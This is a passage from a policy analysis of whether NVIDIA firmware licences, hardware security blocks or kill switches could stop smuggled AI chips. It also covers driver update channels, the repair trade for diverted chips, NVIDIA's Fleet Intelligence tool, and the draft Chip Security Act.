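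None of these studies estimates the cost per chip, but the price of an accelerator gives a rough idea of what an attacker might be willing to pay. Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, values 1,700 H100s or equivalent chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. Suppose that developing an attack cost $20 million and applying it cost another $2,000 per chip. These two figures are invented to show how the costs behave:

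| Chips unlocked | Cost per chip |
|---|---|
| 8 | about $2.5 million |
| 1,000 | $22,000 |
| 10,000 | $4,000 |

Petrie's claim depends on the cost of repeating an attack on each chip. A high development cost would stop small smugglers and the company with eight H100s, but a buyer with 10,000 chips could spread it over all of them and might find the attack cheap. If applying the attack cost $50,000 per chip, it would not be worthwhile at any scale for someone who could buy another H100 for $25,000.

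The main attacker in Petrie's 2025 paper is a secret non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. For 10,000 chips, that budget would allow $100,000 each, or four times Burga's price. The project could afford the attack, so the defence would have to rely on the attack being slow, unreliable or likely to damage the chips.

Rohlf agrees that the cost of an attack should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips, but doubts that a software or firmware mechanism can achieve this. If a single programming error let attackers run their own code, they could exploit it on every chip of the same type at little extra cost, without opening any of them. He also thinks that a state with a large supply of chips could usually carry out the physical attacks.

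CNAS's report cites the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a protected processor for keys and other secrets, as a success. Rohlf accepts that it has largely held up in recent years, but expects attackers to invest far more in evading export controls than in unlocking phones.

Rohlf's argument about programming errors is the stronger one, because the difficulty of physical attacks does not prevent such errors. Petrie proposes careful testing, outside reviewers and rewards for privately reporting flaws. These measures could reduce errors, but the owner of a diverted chip would not install an update that fixed one.

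The evidence on physical attacks is mixed. O'Gara and colleagues report that scanning electron microscopes and focused ion beams, which attackers can use to examine and alter chips, are getting cheaper. Attackers can also use manufacturers' methods for investigating faulty chips. However, smaller features and additional metal layers make it harder to find the right circuit. Much of the research on protection concerns smart cards and other low-power chips, and researchers have not extensively tested existing methods on AI accelerators.

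CNAS warns that commercial security features aren't usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. It suggests tamper evidence as a feasible next step, which could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. But inspectors probably can't enter the country where the company with the eight H100s is based, so tamper evidence would not deter it.

Burga wants the US government to let companies export more chips to some countries if the chips have strong security features. Those features would have to be hard to circumvent, for example by requiring time or money in proportion to the number of chips. But he advises against using them to justify exports to China or Russia, because a motivated state might circumvent them. Diverted chips may well end up in those countries.

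### Thousands of checks instead of one

Petrie acknowledges in a 2025 paper that a firmware check can have single points of failure, and proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into future chips. Each block requires its own licence and controls a simple but essential operation, such as directing data to the correct part of the chip. If the block's allowance runs out, the operation stops. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

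Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Even 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

If an attack on one block succeeds 99% of the time and every attempt is independent, the chance of defeating 1,000 blocks without a failure is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. But the attempts would be far from independent if all the blocks shared a design flaw, and a stolen licence key would unlock every block that accepts it. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several block designs, including some that use different cryptography or none.

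Manufacturers can't add these blocks to existing chips. Petrie expects new hardware to take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the chips already in use. He also warns that a fault in a block could stop a lawful chip.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie, Aarne and others, also includes time-limited licences. The authors note that if the chip needed a licence even for ordinary use, the requirement would work as a remote off-switch. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose using offline licensing to help pause the largest AI training runs, but acknowledge that not all the mechanisms they discuss are ready to deploy.

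### The missing prototype

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says only that firmware licences "may be possible" on current chips. A report by O'Gara and colleagues draws on an August 2024 workshop that included hardware security researchers. It lists basic open questions, such as how well existing secure boot systems would protect a licensing scheme and how to verify licences across hundreds of thousands of chips.

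Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take 3 months. About two years later, in April 2026, Ansari still classed hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing as plausible mechanisms without working prototypes. He was more optimistic about renewable licences that build on existing commercial security features, but thought that making them withstand a hostile state would need more research. His ratings rely on published work, so NVIDIA or another manufacturer could have a private prototype that he didn't know about.

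CNAS estimates that leading companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop adequate hardware security. It thinks they could release an early firmware version sooner, as an extra precaution for exports to places with a high risk of diversion.

Supporters of licensing have pointed to Intel On Demand, which showed that a chipmaker could sell hardware with some features that customers had to buy licences to unlock. But Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial software defined silicon initiative* reports that Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documentation from its website. Intel may have lost interest in the product, so this doesn't mean that the licences were insecure. NVIDIA's vGPU leases are still in use, but they run mainly on the customer's computers and don't identify the physical GPU.

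Researchers could test parts of a design without NVIDIA's help. O'Gara and colleagues suggest testing some of the protections against tampering on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Researchers could use a similar prototype to check whether the meter, licence counter and halt work together through repeated restarts, but not to determine how well NVIDIA's own firmware would resist an attacker.

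## Whether updates reach diverted chips

The owner of a diverted chip decides whether to update its software, because NVIDIA doesn't push releases to data-centre GPUs. An administrator downloads a release and installs it, or sets up a server to do so automatically. The company with the eight H100s would therefore install a refusal check only by mistake, or because it badly wanted something else in the same release. NVIDIA could also try withholding updates from diverted chips, so that their software gradually became outdated.

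### Where owners get the software

Most of the software is free to download. NVIDIA runs public package repositories for Linux, one of which lists the open kernel module from release 575.51.03 alongside version 12.9 of the CUDA Toolkit, the compilers and libraries that developers use. NVIDIA also publishes the module's source code on GitHub and on its own server. Other companies distribute the software too. For example, Microsoft's update catalogue for Windows lists an NVIDIA display driver dated 1 September 2026.

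Some downloads need an account. Visitors who try to open a page reserved for members of NVIDIA's developer programme see the notice *Registered Developer Program membership required*. Firmware for the card's ROM and for eight-GPU boards usually comes through the server's manufacturer, which may ask for a serial number or a support contract.

| Channel | What it provides | What the owner usually has to show |
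|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's download servers and Linux repositories | Drivers with GSP firmware, CUDA | Nothing |
| GitHub | Source code of the open kernel module | Nothing |
| Microsoft's update catalogue | Display drivers for Windows | Nothing |
| Container registries | CUDA libraries and frameworks packaged together, without the kernel module | Nothing, or an account |
| NVIDIA's developer programme | Some tools and early releases | An account |
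| Server makers | Firmware for the card's ROM and the board | Varies, sometimes the server's serial number |

The open channels don't check which GPU the software is for. The forum thread *Why can't I download the CUDA Toolkit 12.8 installer?* (2025) includes the log of a download that NVIDIA's server refused. The user's computer requested a file by its web address. The server received information about where the request came from but nothing about a GPU, and a computer making such a request might not even contain one. The user suspected that his location was blocked, though nobody confirmed this, and he could still download the driver.

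NVIDIA could start requiring attestation from a GPU before each download, but a lawful owner could still pass the files on, and they would work on a revoked chip. To prevent that, NVIDIA would have to make a separate file for each chip, for example by including the chip's identity in the firmware's signature. The signature would then be a kind of licence, and the chip would need firmware that required it.

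### What happened when companies blocked downloads

Russia is a useful test because American chip companies left but their products stayed in use. Kholodnova writes in *The technology company “Nvidia” has finally left Russia* that NVIDIA stopped selling hardware there in March 2022, but the well-documented block on driver downloads that year was Intel's. It began on 25 February 2022 and depended on the user's location, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Quietly Resumes Russia Support, Unblocks Software Downloads (Updated with Microsoft Comment)* (2023). Russian users turned to torrents, copies on forums, and virtual private networks (VPNs), which made them appear to be in another country. Intel restored access later that year and described driver downloads as part of its warranty obligations.

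NVIDIA's driver downloads failed in Russia and Belarus on 23 October 2024. *Nvidia blocks access to video card driver updates* (Volokita, 2024) reports that a firewall blocked users but that downloads worked through a VPN. *Users in Russia and Belarus Can Again Download Nvidia Drivers* (www1.ru, 2024) reports that access returned the next day and presumes the cause was a technical error. NVIDIA did not comment. The episode affected drivers for gaming cards and lasted about a day, so it shows only that a simple block by location was easy to bypass.

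NVIDIA does deliberately block some other products by country. In maxuzkikh's *Cannot download and install Maya 2023.1 Omniverse Connector*, a user in Russia could not install part of Omniverse, NVIDIA's platform for 3D simulation, and the reply pointed to sanctions. A user in Kyiv, whom there was no reason to block, got the same error in *Issue with using Nvidia Omniverse in Ukraine (error 403)*. One reply, apparently from NVIDIA, suggested a VPN, and another said the company had to block Ukraine for the time being. ITPro's *Microsoft reportedly blocks Russian Windows 10 and Windows 11 downloads* describes a similar block on Windows, which Russian users could still download through a VPN.

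NVIDIA had much more effect in Russia when it stopped selling and renewing licences for GRID, an older name for its vGPU software. Andreikovets, in *Nvidia no longer sells cloud gaming software licenses to Russian companies*, cites a report in the newspaper Kommersant that a server with two NVIDIA cards could now serve two players at once instead of eight. Cloud gaming prices began to rise. The cards and drivers had not changed, but the companies had built their service on software that needed a licence from NVIDIA. The owner of a diverted H100 does not depend on vGPU licences in this way.

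In China, the network may disrupt downloads more than NVIDIA does. In the forum thread *Extremely bad availability of China CDN*, one person replied that users in China had complained about NVIDIA's website for more than five years, including about downloads for machine learning. In every case he remembered, the problem disappeared when the user switched to a VPN, so he suspected China's internet filtering.

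Users in a blocked country don't need a VPN if someone outside it downloads each release and sends it to them. The files are easy to pass on. NVIDIA's Linux package for cuBLAS, a library for matrix arithmetic and one of the larger parts of CUDA, is 555 MB, and the Windows driver in Microsoft's catalogue is about 1.1 GB, so both fit on a memory stick.

Code signing makes it safer for the owner of the eight H100s to use GSP firmware copied from a stranger, because the chip checks the signature and rejects firmware that has been tampered with. The check doesn't cover the rest of the driver package, which could contain malicious code, but a careful owner could compare copies from several sources.

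Withdrawing a download also does not disable copies already in use. NVIDIA ended support for its old vGPU licence server on 31 July 2023 and no longer offers the software. Servers customers had already installed kept working in read-only mode.

### Diverted chips in use

Nobody knows how many diverted accelerators are running. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from reported cases, allowing for uncertainty in those reports. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s.

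The listings are weak evidence, as Grunewald and Fist acknowledge. Several dealers may have advertised the same chips, and some may have had none. They also write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, although their own range starts at 10,000. In 2023, they had estimated a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024, assuming a concerted smuggling effort. The new median is about 11 times that number.

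Court cases confirm that individual smuggling schemes are large. A June 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) lists one case involving $160 million of H100 and H200 chips that people exported or tried to export, and another involving $510 million of servers. Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) puts the second case at $2.5 billion. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion* reports an estimate that $1 billion of NVIDIA chips reached China in three months of 2025. NVIDIA long said there was no evidence of diversion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, eventually told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA chips, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*.

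Smugglers have also interfered with the records an authority would use to decide which chips to revoke. TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up* cites a report that some buyers duplicated server serial numbers while evading inspections. If an inspector finds the expected serial numbers on other machines, the authority may not revoke the diverted chips.

NVIDIA argues that diverted chips are a bad purchase because it won't support them. In March 2026, it told Axios that it "does not provide any service or support for such systems". In July, it also ruled out updates, saying that diverted products would have "no service, support, or updates", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*.

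NVIDIA can refuse to help a customer or replace a broken part, but it can't keep updates from diverted chips while anyone can download its drivers without identifying a GPU. The owner of the eight H100s can install the same public release that a lawful data centre uses.

A repair trade in China has replaced some of the missing service. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reports that about a dozen small companies repair NVIDIA's AI chips, mostly H100s. They test software, find faults in circuit boards and memory, and replace broken parts. One company repairs up to 500 chips a month and charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU. It tests its repairs in a room that can hold 256 servers and simulates a customer's data centre. Another can handle 200 a month and charges about 10% of the original price.

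These repair prices undermine NVIDIA's claim that using restricted products without its support is a "nonstarter, both technically and economically". At Burga's price of $25,000 for an H100, a repair costs between 6% and 11% of the price of a new chip. NVIDIA usually replaces a faulty GPU free under a three-year warranty, so repairs are a modest extra cost for owners of diverted chips.

The size of the repair trade also gives a rough check on the smuggling estimate. People in the trade say that a GPU usually runs for two to five years before it needs repair, so 140,000 diverted chips in use would need between 28,000 and 70,000 repairs a year. The two companies that gave figures can each repair an average of 350 chips a month, and a dozen companies of that size could repair about 50,000 a year. The estimate is therefore plausible, but the repair figures are the companies' own maximums, the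 other ten companies may be smaller, and some of the A100s they repair entered China legally before the 2022 ban.

It is less clear how well diverted chips work together in very large clusters, where a buyer would most need help from NVIDIA's engineers. Tom's Hardware writes that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on "potentially smuggled" Blackwell GPUs. If that is right, the lack of official support didn't stop Moonshot from training a model, which is one of the most demanding uses of these chips.

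### How long an old driver stays useful

An owner who avoids a refusal check by not updating gives up later improvements. How much the owner loses depends on how much new software an old driver can run. NVIDIA has made old drivers work with new software for longer, because lawful customers don't like replacing drivers.

NVIDIA groups CUDA releases into major versions, so releases 13.1 and 13.2 both belong to CUDA 13. Since CUDA 11, a driver that can run one release of a major version can generally run programs built with later releases of the same version. NVIDIA's *Minor Version Compatibility* lists the oldest suitable driver as R450 for CUDA 11, R525 for CUDA 12 and R580 for CUDA 13. Each driver also runs programs built for earlier versions of CUDA.

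NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* shows how long the company maintains its recent driver branches:

| Driver branch | Type | End of support | Newest major version of CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R535 | Long-term support | June 2026 | 12 |
| R580 | Long-term support | June 2028 | 13 |
| R595 | Production | March 2027 | 13 |
| R610 | New features | August 2026 | 13 |

An old driver has some limits even within one major version. A program gets an error if it calls a function that needs a newer driver. NVIDIA also warns about programs that rely on PTX, an intermediate form of GPU code that the driver translates into instructions for the chip. An older driver can't translate PTX from a newer toolkit, but developers can avoid the need for translation by compiling directly for the intended chip.

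An owner can sometimes move to a newer major version of CUDA without replacing the old kernel module, too. For data-centre GPUs, NVIDIA offers a "forward compatibility package", which supplies a newer libcuda and related libraries for use with an older kernel module. NVIDIA lists these packages publicly, including a 92 MB one that provides CUDA 13.2. Such a package would deliver a refusal check built into libcuda but not one built into the GSP firmware, because the owner would keep the old kernel module and its matching firmware.

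An owner who never updates the driver also misses bug fixes. In the notes for driver 580.126.16, NVIDIA describes a fix that makes one part of the GPU send lifetime data to the security processor once an hour instead of every 20 milliseconds. Another stops the nvidia-smi tool from triggering a check of the card's stored settings during computation. The notes don't make clear whether these faults affect Hopper, but a large Hopper cluster that never installs fixes will probably run into some bugs that newer drivers have fixed.

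Security fixes matter less to a company that runs only its own programs on diverted chips in disconnected servers than to a cloud company. Many driver flaws are dangerous because one user of a machine could exploit them to attack another, which is less of a risk when one company runs all the programs. Firmware flaws could even be useful to that company, since they might let it disable a check.

Missing out on speed improvements is a larger potential loss. MLPerf is an industry benchmark that measures how quickly computers train and run AI models, and companies often resubmit the same hardware with newer software. In 2024, NVIDIA reported that 512 H100s completed MLPerf's GPT-3 training test up to 27% faster than a year earlier. But much of the gain in such cases comes from libraries and frameworks above the driver, which an owner can update without changing the kernel module or the GSP firmware.

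### A Hopper cluster frozen at the end of 2026

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a company is running 1,000 diverted H100s on an R580 driver release with no refusal check. NVIDIA adds a check to the GSP firmware in every later release, including later R580 releases, so the company never updates its driver again.

The table's dates after June 2028 are projections. NVIDIA released CUDA 11, 12 and 13 in 2020, 2022 and 2025, so CUDA 14 might appear in 2028. NVIDIA eventually stops supporting old generations, even for lawful owners. It says R580 is the last branch for Volta and earlier GPUs, although existing programs will continue to run on them. Volta was about eight years old when R580 came out, and Hopper will reach that age in 2030.

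The last column is based on the deliberately harsh assumption that updates make a lawful cluster 27% faster every year and that the frozen cluster gets none of the improvement.

| End of year | What has changed | What the frozen cluster can run | Speed compared with an updated cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Support for R595 has ended | Nearly all CUDA 13 software | 79% |
| 2028 | Support for R580 has ended, and CUDA 14 may be out | CUDA 13 software, and perhaps CUDA 14 through a compatibility package | 62% |
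| 2029 | Some frameworks may have dropped CUDA 13 | Older framework versions, or newer ones that the company adapts | 49% |
| 2030 | NVIDIA may be retiring Hopper | The same, with more work to adapt new software | 38% |

The average over the four rows is 57%, compared with zero for a cluster stopped by a working refusal check. The true loss is probably much smaller than the table suggests. Engineers find the easiest improvements soon after a chip comes out, so gains of 27% are unlikely to continue for four years. The frozen cluster would also get library updates for as long as the libraries supported CUDA 13.

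The cluster doesn't become slower either. If it could train a certain model in 30 days in 2026, it could still do so in 2030 with the same software. The company would fall behind competitors who updated, but it would keep the performance it had paid for.

Repairs would add a cost unrelated to the frozen driver. If each chip needed one repair every two to five years, the company would need 200 to 500 repairs a year. At the first repairer's prices, these would cost between $280,000 and $1.4 million a year, or roughly 1% to 6% of the cost of replacing all the chips at $25,000 each.

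Freezing the driver would be a bigger drawback if the company needed a new feature that depended on a driver update. The company could then test the new release on one server and keep the rest on the old one. If the H100 accepts the old GSP firmware again after running the new, the company could restore that server and lose nothing. If the new release raised a rollback counter that covers this firmware, the company would lose the use of at most that one server. It would learn what the update did before risking its other chips, and it could tell other owners.

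Withholding updates is therefore a slow and weak penalty. It could still influence a buyer still choosing between a diverted H100 and a legal alternative, particularly one without programmers who can maintain old software.

### Chips already sold and chips still to be made

Owners of H100s and Blackwell GPUs can keep using the driver, firmware and CUDA releases they already have, none of which is known to contain a refusal check. Even if NVIDIA stopped selling these chips, the old releases would still start them.

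A future generation of chips will have no such old files. It will need firmware built for its own architecture and a driver that recognises it, so the oldest software an owner can use will be what NVIDIA releases at launch. If the GSP firmware in that release and every later one contained a refusal check, the owner would have no check-free version to go back to. RTX 3060 owners were in this position until NVIDIA released driver 470.05.

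A driver released before a chip's design was finished would have no firmware for it, so new chips can't run on old drivers. The forum post *It looks like Nvidia has 3 types of driver branches* illustrates this with a table that lists only R595 and R610 as supporting Blackwell Ultra, the B300's architecture. The table probably omits earlier branches that also support it, because B300s were in use before R595 appeared. It also gives a different end date for R580 than NVIDIA does.

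The launch firmware would have to require an expiring licence, because a deny-list written before anyone had diverted the new chips would contain none of them. NVIDIA would then have to supply licences to lawful owners from the first day.

NVIDIA might be able to make newly manufactured H200s or B300s require a minimum firmware version without waiting for a new architecture, much as it did with the revised GeForce cards of 2021. Those chips would reject older firmware files that earlier chips of the same model accept. NVIDIA would need either rollback protection that covers the GSP firmware or a new chip identifier that the older releases don't recognise.

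Buyers of smuggled chips seem to want new models quickly, which would help a policy of requiring licences on the next generation from launch. Grunewald and Fist date the launch of Blackwell GPUs to December 2024, and by July 2025 Chinese traders told BNN Bloomberg that demand was moving to the B200, a Blackwell GPU. They said a server with eight B200s cost more than 3 million yuan, or about $420,000. Chips that required a licence would be worth little to these buyers unless they could defeat the signed firmware.

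Buyers could respond by purchasing older chips, which might make an H100 or B200 without the check more valuable. The supply would be limited to chips NVIDIA had already made, including those that lawful data centres sell when they upgrade. With repairs, these chips could run well into the 2030s, though each would do less work than a new one.

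## What vendors and legislators have committed to

Only NVIDIA can sign firmware for its GPUs, so adding a refusal check to that firmware would need either NVIDIA's consent or a law requiring it. NVIDIA has publicly opposed kill switches since 2025. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which deals with diverted chips, but its published drafts focus on finding the chips and don't require anyone to disable them.

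### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in the H20, a Hopper chip NVIDIA had designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and American experts' claims that NVIDIA already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

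A few days later, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that NVIDIA's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that a switch built into a chip is a single point of failure, because criminals and hostile states would look for a way to use it too. He contrasted such a switch with features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, which the owner chooses and controls.

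One of Reber's examples was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip promoted by the US government in 1993 that gave officials a way to decrypt messages. In 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a 16-bit checksum protected the data officials needed. After about 65,000 tries, a user could find false data that passed the check, and then use the chip's encryption without giving officials a way to decrypt the messages. The example supports Reber's view that such schemes have dangerous flaws, but because this flaw helped users escape government control, it is better evidence that owners would defeat a refusal check than that outsiders would take it over.

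NVIDIA's reply to the Chinese regulator doesn't rule out every kind of refusal, since an expiring licence, for example, needs no remote access to the chip. But Reber's "should not" clearly covers a licence that the owner can't decline. NVIDIA's vGPU software does stop CUDA when a licence is missing, but customers choose to buy that software and can use their GPUs without it.

NVIDIA had a commercial reason to make these statements, since it wanted to keep selling to China. The statements are good evidence that it didn't want to build a refusal check in 2025, but they don't show that it couldn't. They would also make it harder for NVIDIA to change its mind, because customers who had relied on them would have reason to doubt its later assurances.

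### Fleet Intelligence

In 2025, NVIDIA instead introduced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as a free service, available as an open-source project, that shows customers where their GPUs are, monitors their condition and verifies their integrity cryptographically. Customers install a small program, called an agent, on their servers. It sends information about the GPUs and servers to a cloud service that NVIDIA manages. The agent can't change a GPU's settings or stop it from working.

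On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use the tool. These companies will be able to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. NVIDIA also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

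The requirement seems to build on an earlier one. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official NVIDIA partners.

According to the Chinese-language World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, NVIDIA's tool for tracking GPUs overseas is meant to help customers produce evidence for the government and for NVIDIA's own inspections. It is neither a locator built into the chip nor a remote switch, and NVIDIA can't catch smugglers with it alone.

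Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia buys 1,000 GPUs and secretly sells eight of them. The agent keeps reporting the other 992. An auditor who compares the reports with the sales records can see that eight are missing, but the company may claim that they are broken or in storage. The auditor then has to visit. If the company can't produce the eight GPUs, the authority can revoke them, but they will keep running because their new owner has no reason to install the agent.

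This could still help with revocation, because the authority might learn of a diversion in weeks instead of years. Attestation could confirm which chip produced a report, but the company controls the server and can edit the open-source agent, so an auditor needs separate evidence of the chip's location.

The tool's coverage is also small. NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which may be fewer than were smuggled into China in 2024 alone. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for that year is 140,000.

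At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained why the company struggles to track diverted chips. NVIDIA sells chips to computer makers, which sell complete systems to data centres and cloud companies. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports that NVIDIA requires its direct customers to obey the export rules but has very little visibility beyond them. Huang described three remedies: Fleet Intelligence, a stronger compliance team and closer work with the government. These help to detect or prevent diversion, but they would not stop a chip that had already disappeared from running.

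NVIDIA has more leverage over companies that want more chips. It suspended shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, after staff at one site wouldn't let it open certain boxes. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's general counsel also put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang said that NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating. NVIDIA can also threaten to stop selling to a neocloud that refuses to install the agent.

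### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make some of this monitoring a legal requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in March 2026, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). By November, the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

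On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker who had to approve the Act's inclusion in the final defence bill did so. Eastland, in an article carried by Business Standard, cites people familiar with the talks who said the Act had changed very little. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text and Congress had not passed the bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

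Bill Huizenga, one of the Act's sponsors, offered a full version of it as an amendment to the House defence bill on 28 June 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone had illegally diverted a chip.

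The amendment does not insist on location checks. The Secretary could accept any of these:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements that all chips are accounted for, from an American company that securely controls them or another company the Secretary trusts
- a location check that measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted server
- another method that gives good evidence that the chip hasn't been diverted.

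The location check relies on the speed of light. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within 4 milliseconds can be at most 400 kilometres from it. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in China. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The chip also needs a secure key, because otherwise another machine near the server could answer in its place.

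A company could comply with the Chip Security Act through audits alone, without any new software on the chip. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal experience, objects that the audits need only be "periodic". She thinks inspections should be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows when inspectors will come has time to move incriminating equipment.

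Lawmakers weakened the Act as it moved through Congress. The original bill, available on the U.S. Congress website, required location verification on the chips themselves. Rehman compares that bill with the committee's version. Huizenga's amendment made further changes.

| | Original bill, May 2025 | House committee version, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | A way to verify diversion, within one year | The same, but only as far as it fits the Secretary's own recommendations |
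| Rule on reporting failed checks | Due within 180 days | Due within one year | Optional |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Acting on that study | The Secretary must require suitable mechanisms | The Secretary may require them | The Secretary may require them |

Nothing in Huizenga's amendment may be "construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. A requirement for expiring licences would almost certainly fall under this clause, because a chip without a valid licence would not run.

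The clause removes any order to require a kill switch, but it doesn't clearly forbid the Secretary from requiring one. It uses the word "direct", and "allow" would have made a firmer ban. Another clause preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers. The Secretary could therefore argue that existing export law allows a refusal check as a condition of an export licence. A company that opposed this could answer that Congress singled out kill switches because it didn't want them.

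The amendment does require a study that could cover refusal. Two years after the Act became law, and every year for three years after that, the Secretary would have to assess ways to strengthen the mechanisms. The assessment would cover methods to stop tampering and any others the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use". An expiring licence is one such method, but the Secretary would not have to include it.

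In the study, the Secretary would have to estimate each method's cost, its effect on performance and the new security flaws it might introduce. The Secretary would also have to estimate the cost of circumventing each method at scale, which is missing from the design studies.

If the Act became law in December 2026 on these terms, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027 and the first study by December 2028. The Secretary would then have until the end of 2030 to require stronger mechanisms, and NVIDIA may be retiring Hopper by then.

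The requirements would apply when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers a chip abroad. A GPU already installed in a foreign data centre would not need a mechanism while it stayed with the same owner. The company with the eight H100s would break the law by moving them without one, but it already has chips it was not supposed to receive.

The amendment would allow, but not require, the Secretary to keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user. An authority that wanted to revoke diverted chips would need such a record, and Rehman argues that Congress should make it compulsory.

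### Foster's plan for a licence at start-up

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former physicist, has proposed preventing advanced chips from starting unless they are properly licensed under the export controls. In May 2025, he told Reuters that he planned a bill ordering the government to write rules for this check, along with rules requiring companies to track exported chips. He later co-sponsored the Chip Security Act with Huizenga, whose amendment includes the tracking but not the start-up check.

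An export licence is a legal permission that the government gives an exporter, so the chip would need a digital version that its firmware could check. If that version never expired, a smuggler could buy a chip with a valid one and the chip would still start after it was diverted. Foster's plan would help with revocation only if the digital licence expired, as in Petrie's design, or if the chip had to request a new one at each start.

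Foster's dealings with NVIDIA are a reason to be cautious about industry claims that such rules are technically impossible. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed chip-security mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported that NVIDIA had privately told Foster the tracking requirements were technically doable. NVIDIA made its own tracking tool compulsory for neoclouds less than three weeks after that report. Making a chip refuse to run is harder than tracking it, so none of this shows that NVIDIA thinks a secure licence check is feasible.

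### Whether export rules cover free drivers

Existing law might limit the support NVIDIA can give to diverted chips. General Prohibition 10 of the export regulations forbids anyone to sell, move, finance, store, use or otherwise service an item if they know someone has violated the regulations in connection with it. If NVIDIA knew a server had been smuggled and sent an engineer to fix it, it would probably be breaking this rule. The rule gives NVIDIA a legal reason, in addition to its commercial ones, to refuse to support diverted systems.

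American export regulations generally don't cover publicly available software that people can pass on without restriction. NVIDIA's open kernel module fits that description well, since its licences let anyone copy and modify it. The closed libraries are less clear, because they are free to download but have more restrictive terms. Software that contains encryption also has special rules.

The Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips in November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new rule on remote access covers the chips and "associated software and technology". That phrase doesn't necessarily include a driver that anyone can download, because the regulations generally don't cover published software.

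General Prohibition 10 could still matter, because the Commerce Department could argue that NVIDIA, by supplying a driver, services every chip that runs it. The department interpreted the rule broadly in May 2025, when it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate it.

The argument would probably fail because the rule requires knowledge. The regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and a company can't escape the rule by deliberately avoiding the facts. Huang has acknowledged that smugglers move computers containing NVIDIA chips. But someone who downloads a driver from a public server doesn't identify a GPU, so NVIDIA doesn't know that the download is for a particular smuggled chip. The government has not applied the rule to a public driver in any well-known case.

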